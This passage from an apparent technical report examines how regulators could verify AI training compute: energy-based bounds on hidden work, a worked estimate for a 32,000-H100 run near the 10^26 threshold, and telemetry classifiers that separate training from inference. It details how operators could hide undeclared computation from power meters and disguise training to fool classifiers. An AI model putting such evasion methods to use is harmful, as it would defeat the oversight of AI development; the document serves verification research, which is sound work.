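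Overhead makes it harder to infer computation from energy use, because a chip uses overhead energy even when it does little work. *Energy Calculus* (2026) points out that a GPU at 10% utilization draws far more than 10% of its peak power. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with the same data and number of passes, so both runs needed essentially the same arithmetic. The run with small batches took almost 27 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours, while the run with batches eight times as large took just over five hours and used 30. A verifier who converted energy to operations at a fixed rate would conclude that the first run had done about four times as much computation.

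Researchers often handle overhead by measuring it while the chip is idle and subtracting it. *Wattchmen* (2026) does this to calculate the energy of individual GPU instructions. A verifier can't safely do the same because the operator controls the fans, the clock speeds and the chip's idle state. An operator could raise the overhead during calibration, then lower it and use the difference for hidden work.

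### Why the energy per operation varies

Kimpson and colleagues identify four properties of a workload that change r, and measured three of them on an A100.

Number format has the largest effect on energy per operation, because multipliers for shorter numbers are smaller and use less energy. Switching from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers typically cut the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5.

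Power draw also depends on the values being multiplied, because a transistor uses most of its energy when it switches. If a matrix contains only zeros, the bits entering the multiplier never change, but if neighbouring entries have opposite bit patterns, every bit flips on each tick. On the A100, the most energy-intensive values typically took 1.88 times as much energy per operation as the least intensive, with everything else held constant. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had already seen the power of an A100 vary by up to 67% on matrix multiplications of the same size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the higher-power version in their test ran about 4% slower, so it used roughly 74% more energy per operation.

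The location of the data made only a 4% difference, but this result comes from large matrix multiplications, which do hundreds of operations on each byte they fetch. Reading a number from the chip's main memory (HBM) takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading it from memory next to the arithmetic units. Energy per operation would therefore vary much more for work limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating text.

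The last property is voltage. Energy per operation rises with the square of the supply voltage, which a chip raises and lowers along with its clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't measure this effect because they could not fix the clock speed on their cluster. They assume voltage varies by about 10% either way, so energy per operation varies by a factor of about 1.5 across that range. Clock speed alone doesn't affect r, since a faster clock raises the rate of operations and the power in proportion.

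Across all tested combinations of number format and values, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (8-bit integers, all zeros) to 19.5 picojoules (32-bit numbers with energy-intensive values). An A100 that averages 250 watts for an hour uses 900,000 joules, enough for between 4.6 × 10^16 and 1.1 × 10^18 operations. If the verifier knows that the work was in fp16, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, or 4.1 × 10^17 to 8.2 × 10^17 operations, which leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two.

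These figures don't carry over to other chips. *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs* (2020) measured an integer division at about 4.2 microjoules on NVIDIA's Volta generation and 7.2 on the newer Turing, so a newer generation doesn't always use less energy for the same operation.

### How much work an operator could hide

Kimpson and colleagues then consider an operator who declares some work, runs it, and secretly runs something else on the same chip. The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared and how much energy the chip used. The operator can hide only as much work as fits within both the energy the verifier has to accept as normal and the time left on the machine.

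| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| F_max | Peak rate in the declared format, fp16 | 312 trillion operations a second |
| h | Declared work as a share of what the chip could do at F_max | Chosen by the operator |
| r_high, r_low | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules |
| r_hidden | Lowest energy that one extra, hidden operation can cost | 0.51 picojoules |
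| ΔP | Gap between the highest and lowest overhead | 41.2 watts |
| γ | Peak rate of the hidden format divided by F_max | 2, if the hidden work is in int8 |

The energy limit takes three steps. The verifier first works out the most energy that an honest run could have used, which is the declared operations multiplied by r_high, plus the highest overhead. Any reading below that total could be honest, so it can't trigger an alarm. The operator then runs the declared work as cheaply as possible, at r_low and with the lowest overhead. The gap between the two totals is spare energy, and the operator can spend it on hidden operations at r_hidden each:

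hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔP × time) ÷ r_hidden

The time limit is simpler. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h for hidden work. If hidden operations run γ times as fast as declared ones, then

hidden operations ≤ (1 − h) × γ × F_max × time

The bound is whichever of the two limits is smaller.

An A100 running at its fp16 peak for one hour could do 1.12 × 10^18 operations, which is its declared capacity. If the operator declares 30% of that, or 3.4 × 10^17 operations, the uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per declared operation leaves about 367,000 joules of spare energy, and 41.2 watts of overhead for an hour adds another 148,000. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, the total of 515,000 joules is enough for about 1.0 × 10^18 hidden operations, or 0.90 times the chip's capacity. The remaining 70% of the hour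 would allow 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 times capacity, so energy is the tighter limit. The verifier therefore can't rule out hidden work three times as large as the declared work.

The limits change with the amount of declared work:

| Declared share (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | Bound, as a multiple of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
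| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The more work an operator declares, the more energy it can use for hidden work without detection, but the less time the chip has left to do that work. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity and hidden work could reach 1.16 times the full capacity. Hidden work can exceed capacity because capacity is defined in fp16 operations, and the chip does int8 operations twice as fast.

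Above 42% of peak, the energy limit is looser than the time limit. The verifier could calculate the time limit from the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the period, so under these worst-case assumptions the power meter adds nothing. Most large training runs probably fall in this range. For instance, H100s run at 50% of peak in the European Commission's worked example of estimating compute.

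The bound of 1.16 also depends on the hidden work being in int8. Kimpson and colleagues argue that int8 isn't practical for training a frontier model from scratch, so a verifier who worries only about hidden training might assume fp16. Hidden operations then use at least 0.76 picojoules each and run no faster than declared ones, and the worst case falls to 0.66, when the operator declares 34% of capacity. The declared and hidden shares add up to 100%, so the verifier still can't rule out from the meter reading that the chip was busy for the whole period.

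### How the A100 figures were measured

To find r_high and r_low, Kimpson and colleagues ran one matrix multiplication repeatedly on an A100, testing 60 combinations of number format, values and data location. They calculated the number of operations from the size of the matrices, and measured energy by reading the chip's energy counter before and after bursts of about 1.5 seconds.

The measured overhead ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts across 25 windows without any computation. Conditions varied from a cold chip with no program loaded to a chip that had just finished heavy work. Allowing for a meter error of 5% widened the gap between the highest and lowest readings to 41.2 watts.

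In a separate experiment to measure the energy that each hidden operation adds, the researchers ran the same declared work in ten-second windows and added increasing amounts of hidden work to the idle time. Dividing total energy by total operations would have included overhead that the chip uses anyway. Energy rose linearly with the hidden work, by 0.53 picojoules for each int8 operation and 0.77 for each fp16 operation. The calculations use 0.51 and 0.76, the lower ends of the statistical uncertainty.

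The bound combines the most favourable value of each quantity for the operator, and a real chip might not reach all of them at once. To see how much an operator could hide in practice, the researchers built a cheating schedule. In the honest run, the chip multiplied values that take a lot of energy to multiply, then idled until the ten seconds were up. In the cheating run, it did the same declared operations on values that take less energy, then filled the spare time with hidden int8 work until its energy use roughly matched the honest run's. With 10% of capacity declared, the honest run used 1,291 joules and the cheating run used 1,279, although the cheating run included hidden operations worth 19% of capacity.

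The largest hidden load that passed was 41% of capacity, with 21.6% declared. The theoretical bound at that declared load is 72%. When the declared load was above about 24%, the test programs were too slow to fit the extra work into the window. The true worst case for this meter is therefore between 41% and 116% of capacity. The upper figure falls to 91% if it is calculated from the speeds the chip reached in practice instead of its published peaks.

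The 41% figure needs careful interpretation, though, because the hidden operations use about 0.54 picojoules each. That is close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful to an operator.

### What more information would buy

A verifier who can do more than read the meter can lower the bound considerably. Each row in this table keeps the conditions above it:

| Added condition | What it changes | Worst-case bound |
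|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | Starting point | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work at a known clock speed | Uncertainty per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much as running a real language model | Cheapest hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
| Chip known to be loaded throughout | Overhead gap falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

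Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it uses with the real data, so the operator can no longer claim that its data contained values that take more energy to process. The verifier's chips won't match the operator's exactly, and the 0.05 picojoules is an assumed allowance for that difference. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2 to 3%, which supports the allowance for identical chips. With an allowance of 0.2 picojoules, their figure for chips from different vendors, the bound would be about 0.54.

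Re-running the declared work helps very little if the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, because the operator could have run the work at a lower voltage than the verifier did. The bound then stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues see three ways to learn the clock speed: the chip could report it in a signed statement, the data centre could lock it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick it up from the chip's radio emissions. None of these is ready for use, so no verifier can get the bound down to even 0.34 today.

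Requiring the hidden work to be useful lowers the bound by the largest proportion. The researchers took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted most of its arithmetic to int8 and ran it on real text. Each operation used about 2.5 or 3.2 picojoules, depending on the layer's configuration, which is roughly five times the energy of multiplying zeros. The same spare energy is therefore enough for about a fifth as many useful operations. This bound assumes the operator wants to do useful work, though, and useful work that takes less energy per operation would raise it again.

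The final condition rules out the overhead of a cold chip, because a chip that works throughout the period can't be cold. Overhead still makes up about 70% of the remaining 0.059. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that measuring this overhead directly through a trusted channel would halve the bound to 0.030.

### Assumptions and their consequences

These figures assume that the operator can't tamper with the meter and that random measurement errors cancel out over time. The experiments used the A100's internal energy counter, which an operator could tamper with. A separate meter on the supply cable would also measure conversion losses and cooling, which would widen the overhead gap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) later reported readings from external current sensors on an H200.

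The calculations also assume that the declared work ran. If an operator declared a weather simulation and never ran it, they could use all the energy and machine time declared for it on something else, and the total reading would look normal. A power meter can't detect this, so the verifier needs another check, such as rerunning samples of the declared work and comparing the outputs.

The numbers come from one type of chip on one cluster, and the voltage barely changed during the experiments. An operator who could set the voltage freely would have more room to hide work. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the result to a whole data centre, because an operator with many chips can also choose how to spread the declared work among them.

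Overhead is likely to be much less certain outside the laboratory. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power, but industry experts told them the figure could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. For a 10.2-kilowatt server with eight H100s, the difference is about 3 kilowatts, or 380 watts per GPU, which is nine times the gap measured on the A100.

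### Limiting or auditing compute by energy alone

To limit computation by capping energy, a regulator has to assume how much energy each operation uses. On A100s, 10^25 fp16 operations of matrix multiplication would use between 3.1 and 6.1 gigawatt-hours at the cards, depending mainly on the values being multiplied. To guarantee that nobody exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the regulator would have to set the cap at 3.1 gigawatt-hours. But the test data meant to resemble realistic data used nearly as much energy per operation as the most energy-intensive values, so an honest developer would hit the cap after about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold.

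The cap would also allow more computation as chips improve. An H100 running at its rated 700 watts and its fp16 peak uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, less than the lowest fp16 result on the A100. A cap written for A100s would therefore let H100 owners do more than 10^25 operations, and the regulator would have to know which chips the meter covered to correct for this.

Energy readings are more useful for checking a claim that chips were idle. If the operator declares no work, only the uncertainty in overhead can conceal computation. On the A100, that uncertainty could conceal the lowest-energy int8 operations running at 26% of capacity, or about 5% if the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model layer. The verifier would need to know the site's normal idle power, because estimates for servers differ widely.

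Energy readings alone work worst for auditing busy machines. Interpreting the readings is harder than building the sensors, because a verifier also needs the number format, the clock speed and a way to repeat the declared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that dedicated sensors for chips' power draw and similar properties could be ready in one to two years. Even the bound of 0.059 is a share of capacity, so the amount of hidden computation it allows grows with the size of the cluster. If it held for a cluster that could do 10^26 operations in a year at peak, the operator could hide about 6 × 10^24 of them.

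Kimpson and colleagues used only the total energy over a period, which ignores how power rises and falls within it. They expect that a verifier could learn more from the full power trace, because real chips are limited in how fast they can change their power draw. The rhythm of the trace can also help show whether the chips were training a model.

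## Estimating the size of a training run: a worked example

Suppose an operator trains one model on 32,000 H100s for 90 days in fp16. Each chip can do at most about 989 trillion fp16 operations a second, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds, so the run can't have used more than about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. The actual total depends on utilization, the average share of that peak rate the chips reached. At 40% utilization, the run used 9.8 × 10^25 operations. At 41%, it used 1.01 × 10^26, which is over the threshold of 10^26 in the California and New York laws.

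Dividing the 10^26 threshold by the ceiling gives the utilization at which the run crosses it, 40.6%. Working this out early shows how precisely the verifier needs to know the utilization. Here, a difference of one percentage point decides whether the run is over the threshold. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, the crossing point is about 4%, so a verifier who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could be almost certain that the model was over it.

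### Counting from the hardware

The European Commission gives this formula in its 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the average utilization. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the run uses several kinds of chip, H is a weighted average.

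The Commission assumes 50% utilization in its examples, which would put the 32,000-chip run at 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It also rounds the A100's peak to 300 trillion operations a second, about 4% below the datasheet. This rounding is harmless in the examples, which concern models of around a billion parameters, but 4% is more than twice the gap between 9.8 × 10^25 and 10^26.

Its error margin of 30% is wider still. An estimate of 9.8 × 10^25 would be acceptable if the true figure were between 6.9 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. If a regulator applied the same margin to the 10^26 threshold, this run would be clearly below the threshold only if utilization were under 31%, and clearly above it only if utilization were over 58%.

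Most large runs probably fall between those two figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, which includes the crossing point. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% during steady pretraining on newer B300 chips.

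A utilization figure also depends on which peak rate it is measured against. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured rate of 558 trillion operations a second on each H100. That is 56% of NVIDIA's theoretical peak of 989 trillion, but 70% of 794.5 trillion, an estimate of the most an H100 can achieve on real matrix multiplication. A verifier who multiplies a percentage of the achievable rate by the theoretical rate will overstate the total by about a quarter. The example run, at 40% of the theoretical peak, would be at 50% of the achievable one, so this mistake would raise the estimate from 9.8 × 10^25 operations to 1.2 × 10^26.

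| Source of the utilization figure | Utilization | Total for the 32,000-chip run |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, steady pretraining | 21% | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 38 to 43% | 9.4 × 10^25 to 1.06 × 10^26 |
| Commission's assumption | 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 56% | 1.4 × 10^26 |

### Counting from the model

The other standard calculation ignores the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trained on, counting repeats. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, for a total of about six. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, as mixture-of-experts models do, P includes only the active ones.

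A model with 800 billion active parameters trained on 20.5 trillion tokens would need 9.84 × 10^25 operations, so it could be the model in the example. Another 340 billion tokens, less than 2% more data, would bring the total above 10^26.

The formula leaves out some work, mainly in the attention layers, where the number of operations grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues checked the formula against a detailed calculation for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and the detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% apart. They consider this discrepancy small, and for most purposes it is, but if the example model had the same discrepancy, its true total would be 1.05 × 10^26.

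Industry guidance would allow most of that error. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, accepts any set of approximations that changes the total by less than 5%. Like the Commission, the Forum counts operations in every number format equally and leaves out the recalculation of intermediate results.

The Forum considers the calculation from the model more precise and often preferable, while Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware calculation to regulators because it is simple and doesn't reveal the model's design. They suggest that providers report both and use the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the lower figure. Across 23 models for which both calculations were possible, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4. Since honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, they would treat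 only a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. But an operator in this example would need to reduce its figure by only a few per cent to stay under 10^26.

The two calculations can also be equivalent. Developers usually report model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the number of tokens processed each second times 6 × P, divided by the cluster's peak rate. When MFU is used in the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak rate cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D. The two totals would then agree even if the operator had misreported the number of parameters.

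An independent check needs a utilization figure from the chips. The method in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) estimates one from tensor activity and clock speed, without information about the model. But those counters also include work spent recalculating results, so a run with a truthfully reported MFU of 40% could measure as high as about 53%.

### The error budget

Utilization is one of several possible sources of error in the estimate of 9.8 × 10^25. The table gives an illustrative size for each error and the readings that would reduce it.

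| Source of error | Effect on the example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization unknown, 20 to 60% | Total between 4.9 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 | Chip: activity counters and clock speed |
| Chips trained in fp8, not fp16 | Total doubles to 2.0 × 10^26 | Chip: a profiler on a sample of steps |
| Recalculated intermediate results | Counters overstate the legal total by up to a third | Operator's training code |
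| Pauses after crashes | Up to about 9% too high, if utilization excludes them | Scheduler: restarts. Power: drops in draw |
| Steps repeated after crashes | About 3% too high | Scheduler: restarts. Network: number of steps |
| Experiments on the same chips, 5% of the time | 4.9 × 10^24 too high | Scheduler, but only through declared labels |
| Ten days of fine-tuning left out | 2.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 too low | Scheduler: chip-hours. Chip: utilization |
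| 64 servers wrongly included or left out | 1.6 × 10^24 either way | Network: flow records. Scheduler: machine lists |

Every row is large enough to change the verdict on a run this close to the threshold.

The format error is the easiest to overlook. Erben and colleagues describe fp16 as the public industry standard and fp8 as promising. The H100's peak is roughly twice as high in fp8 as in fp16. In fp8, the example run would cross 10^26 at 20% utilization. When a verifier can't separate the formats a chip mixes, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which overstates the total.

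Crashes are routine at this scale. *FFTrainer* (2025) calculates that GPU failures alone give a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs a 91% chance of a breakdown in any three hours. One breakdown every three hours would mean 720 over a 90-day run. *FFTrainer* cites 1,000 seconds to re-establish communication among just 2,048 GPUs after a failure, so 720 restarts would take 200 hours, or 9% of the run. If the job also lost five minutes of completed steps each time, the chips would spend another 60 hours repeating work, or nearly 3% of the run.

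Published estimates of these losses vary. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilization in Llama 3's training by only about 1%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows a much larger drop, from 21% in steady running to 18% when the average includes the slow steps after each restart. Multiplying the steady figure by the whole duration would overstate the total by a sixth.

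*MoFa* (2025), a model of pretraining performance, separates effective training time from start-up, fault recovery and saving checkpoints. The verifier doesn't need to do this if the counters cover the entire period, because the pauses already lower the average. Steps repeated after a crash are harder to account for, since the chips did the work each time. The Commission doesn't list them among its exclusions, but its general rule counts only computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and steps erased by a crash arguably don't.

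Crashes also make it harder to tell which jobs belong to the run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that Meta reported hundreds of unexpected interruptions while pretraining Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, so one run can leave hundreds of records. Erben and colleagues point out that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a hardware failure about every half hour. They suggest that regulators accept totals and averages instead of logs for each GPU. That is sensible for reporting, but a verifier who sees only an average can't check whether the operator left out 64 servers.

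Fine-tuning needs its own utilization figure. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports compute for each phase of training, and the stages after pretraining used 4,000 of about 250,000 GPU-hours. They did about 3.6 × 10^20 operations, or roughly 8% of peak if they ran on the same A100s as pretraining. Ten days of fine-tuning on all 32,000 chips would add 2.2 × 10^24 operations at 8% of peak, or 1.1 × 10^25 at 40%. California's law counts fine-tuning operations, and either amount would take the example model past 10^26.

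A low utilization figure may not hold for every later stage, though. *Thomson* (2026) applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of further training on an existing model. Measured utilization gave 4.6 × 10^23 operations, about 2.2 times the total from assuming 30% throughout. Most of the difference came from a stage with 85% utilization. That is far above the usual range, so a verifier would want to know which counter and peak rate the developers used. They also measured the percentages on a smaller model and applied them to the larger one.

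The disagreement over how to treat experiments is partly about what the rules should be. Both the Commission and the Forum exclude failed experiments and discarded branches. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting all the compute a project uses, with itemised reports, and for exempting work done only to reduce risks to society. Counting everything would make the hardware calculation easier, because nobody would have to decide which jobs count. Under the current rules, an operator just over the threshold can gain by labelling some of its training as an experiment, and only the operator's files would show whether the main run reused the result.

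### Cross-checking with energy

At 700 watts each, 32,000 H100s draw 22.4 megawatts and use about 48 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. A meter on the 4,000 servers would show about 68 gigawatt-hours if each drew the 7.9 kilowatts that Latif and colleagues measured for a server in training.

Metered energy is a good check on how long the chips worked. Suppose the operator claimed that the run lasted only 60 days and that the servers then sat idle for 30, which would cut the estimate from 9.8 × 10^25 operations to 6.6 × 10^25. If each idle server drew the 1.86 kilowatts that Latif and colleagues measured, the servers would have used about 51 gigawatt-hours, 17 fewer than the meter shows. Even if idle servers drew half their rated power, the gap would be about 8 gigawatt-hours.

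Energy measurements can't help the verifier choose between 40% and 41%. To place the run on one side of the threshold, the verifier would need to know the energy per operation to within about 1.6%, but Kimpson and colleagues found differences of 2 to 3% between A100s of the same model.

An operator could also hide undeclared work from a meter. Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity on A100s. No one has published equivalent measurements for the H100, so applying the A100 ratios to this cluster is only an illustration. Hidden work of 41% would be about 10^26 operations, as much as the whole declared run, though their declared load was lower than the 40% in this example. Their theoretical worst case, 116%, would allow 2.9 × 10^26.

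Under the strictest conditions analyzed, which no verifier can meet today, the hidden share falls to 5.9%, or about 1.5 × 10^25 operations here. That would still be enough to train an entire model above the EU's threshold.

### The order of work

A verifier can do the following before asking the operator to explain anything, assuming a cloud provider or another trusted party holds the readings:

1. Establish the chips and the time. Allocation records give the chip-hours, including those of failed attempts, and network flow records help to show which jobs belong together.
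2. Calculate the ceiling with the peak rate of the fastest format the operator could have trained in. For the example this is fp8, and the ceiling is 4.9 × 10^26. A ceiling below the threshold settles the question.
3. Divide the threshold by the ceiling to get the crossing point. If it is as low as the 4% for the EU's threshold, the run is almost certainly over, provided the chips were training for most of the period.
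4. Otherwise, take utilization from the activity counters and clock speeds, averaged over the whole period, and recalculate the total.
5. Compare the energy reading with the chips and the days, to catch a false claim about either.

The verifier must ask for the operator's own records when the range of possible totals still includes the threshold, as it does here. Even a perfect counter reading of 40% could mean 7.4 × 10^25 operations if the chips trained in fp16 and recalculated all their intermediate results, or 2.0 × 10^26 if they trained in fp8 and recalculated none. The verifier can't narrow this range further from the hardware calculation without information about the program. If the operator owns the data centre, the verifier needs the operator's records sooner, because they include the scheduler logs and activity counters.

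The number format, the recalculation settings and a list of jobs by training phase would remove the largest uncertainties and reveal relatively little about the model. The verifier can then ask for the number of active parameters and training tokens, which Erben and colleagues consider more sensitive. In the EU, the Commission can demand such information from providers and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to its guidelines, these enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

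Network readings can test part of the answer. If the operator declares 20.5 trillion tokens in batches of 10 million, the run should have had about 2.05 million steps, each with its own gradient exchange. If flow records showed three million exchanges, the operator would need to explain the difference. But the operator also declares the batch size, and one who understated both the batch size and the total number of tokens by 5% would still match the step count. To catch that, the verifier would have to inspect the training data or repeat some of the steps.

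## Telling training from other work with the chip's own telemetry

The size estimate for the 32,000-chip run was based on the assumption that the chips were training a model. A verifier can check this without seeing the operator's code or data, because training and inference produce different patterns in basic telemetry such as power and memory use.

### Why training is recognizable

In a typical layer, the backward pass does two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone, plus the optimizer update. Rahman and Tajdari consider this a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training. An operator can spread the extra energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it.

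But the constraint applies per token, and telemetry doesn't count tokens. A chip that processes three times as many prompt tokens as a training chip uses roughly as much energy. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) also found in *LLM-PowerTrace* that, in both training and inference, heavier work raises a GPU's power draw only until the chip reaches its limit, after which extra work takes longer instead of drawing more power. A high reading therefore shows only that a chip is busy, and the verifier has to look at how the readings change over time to tell whether it is training.

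Wang and colleagues recorded GPU power every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs that served open models. Fine-tuning has the same steps as other training. Each forward pass produced a short burst of high power, and the backward pass lasted longer, with more variable power. Power dropped sharply whenever the program paused to save a checkpoint. During serving, power rose in short bursts while the chip processed prompts and stayed lower for longer stretches while it generated tokens. Under continuous load, power never fell to the idle level.

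Steady memory use is another sign of training. A training program soon fills memory with parameters, gradients and the optimizer's running averages, then holds roughly the same amount for the rest of the run. Some serving software also reserves its memory at the start, so steady use alone doesn't prove that a chip is training.

A repeating power pattern is also a clue to training, but inference can produce one. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running, the requests started together and finished at similar times, so power rose and fell about once per response.

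Basic telemetry, which takes one reading a second, misses some of this rhythm. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), the power draw of H100s in training swings in cycles lasting from one second to a few tens of seconds. Readings a second apart can properly show only cycles longer than two seconds, so the fastest training steps blur together, while slower steps and checkpoints remain visible.

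A simpler test would use the number of operations a chip does per byte it fetches from memory, the ratio that earlier separated text generation from dense matrix work. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on an H100 with 286 non-training configurations that they chose as difficult cases. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range they measured for training. Prompt processing in 32-bit numbers had almost exactly the same ratio as training.

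### How a classifier learns the difference

A workload classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort readings into types of work. Its developers run programs whose type they know and record the telemetry. They then cut each recording into short windows. At nine readings a second, a 30-second window contains 270 readings.

The next step is to summarize those numbers as features that might distinguish one kind of work from another. Simple features include a window's average power and the range of its memory use. Others measure repetition, such as autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal matches itself a few seconds earlier. If a job repeats every ten seconds, its power now will resemble its power ten seconds ago, so its autocorrelation at that delay will be high.

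The developers then fit a model to the labelled features. Rahman and Tajdari used a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a window by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features, and the trees' combined results give an estimated probability that the window came from training.

Neighbouring windows from one run are nearly identical, so a classifier trained on some of them and tested on the rest could score well by recognizing the run. Developers avoid this by putting all of a run's windows in either the training set or the test set. They can make the test harder by holding out a whole program or chip model.

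Researchers first developed these methods to manage shared research clusters. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides GPU readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on an MIT cluster. The task was to use about 60 seconds of seven readings to identify which of 26 neural network designs was running. The best classifier, also a random forest, was right 93% of the time on windows from the middle of a job, but no method did better than about 83% on the first minute. Tang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the first minute is harder because programs load and prepare data in similar ways whatever the model. The traces from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation, since fine-tuning and serving both began with two flat stretches of power while the software started up.

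The labelled jobs were all training jobs, so the challenge didn't test whether a classifier could separate training from inference. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a later classifier that reached 95% on the same data, but gives reasons to doubt that such results would carry over to commercial data centres. The researchers had run most of the labelled jobs themselves, with more uniform software than real customers use and on only a few kinds of hardware.

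### The 2026 test with nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether telemetry can show if a GPU is training a model, the distinction that matters for rules on AI. They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, and recorded the nine NVML readings once a second. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total. Training accounted for 867 runs, inference for 352, and other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling, for 185. In 421 of the training runs, the program was written to disguise the training.

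The classifier calculates 166 features for each window. It first uses all of them, including absolute levels of power and memory, to decide whether the work is machine learning. If it is, the classifier then distinguishes training from inference using only the shape and rhythm of the readings. Leaving out absolute levels stops it from memorizing the power draw of one chip or the size of one model. It also means that an operator gains nothing at this stage by matching the typical power level of an inference chip.

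Telling training from other work depends on combinations of features. A logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, was 89.8% accurate on the same data, compared with 98.2% for the random forest.

| What the classifier had not seen before | Result |
|---|---|
| New runs, with all nine chip models pooled | 98.2% accurate; caught 98.9% of training; 3.06% false alarms |
| An undisguised program | 97.6% accurate on average |
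| A chip model | 100% accurate on eight models, above 99% on the B200 |
| A type of disguise, average of 20 types | 92.2% detected |
| The hardest types, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43 to 87% detected |
| A type of disguise across several GPUs in one server | 99.6 to 100% detected |

Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% figure as a result for ordinary workloads. But it covers 1,396 runs, and only 983 of their runs were undisguised, so it must include most of the disguised ones. They also report 100% accuracy on new undisguised runs, which would mean no false alarms, and don't reconcile this with the 3.06% false-alarm rate. A verifier should assume the 3.06% rate.

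The result for unseen chip models is useful because a regulator could build one classifier and apply it to new hardware, though it would need examples from a variety of chips. A classifier built from one data-centre GPU was more than 90% accurate on other data-centre GPUs, while one built from a consumer card often fell below 50% on them. The test was also easier than it sounds, because many programs ran on several chip models, so the classifier's examples often included the same program running on a different chip. The 97.6% average for unseen programs is a better guide to how it would handle unfamiliar software.

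Rahman and Tajdari alternated between designing disguises and retraining the classifier for five rounds. After retraining, the classifier caught every type of disguise it had examples of. To test it on new types, they left one type at a time out of the training data, and detection fell below 90% for five of the 20. The average detection rate in this test was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the types designed with knowledge of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average as 98.2%, but that is the overall accuracy.

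The classifier caught almost all disguised jobs that used several GPUs in a server. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to traffic between GPUs over NVLink. None of their nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could have picked it up only indirectly, for instance through changes in power or utilization.

They also used a smart plug at the wall to check the GPU power readings on a desktop computer. Across 13 undisguised workloads, each extra watt on the GPU's sensor corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts in ordinary machine-learning and scientific work. In some disguised runs it drew 180 to 230 watts, a difference that doesn't show up in the nine GPU readings.

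### Ten thousand honest chips

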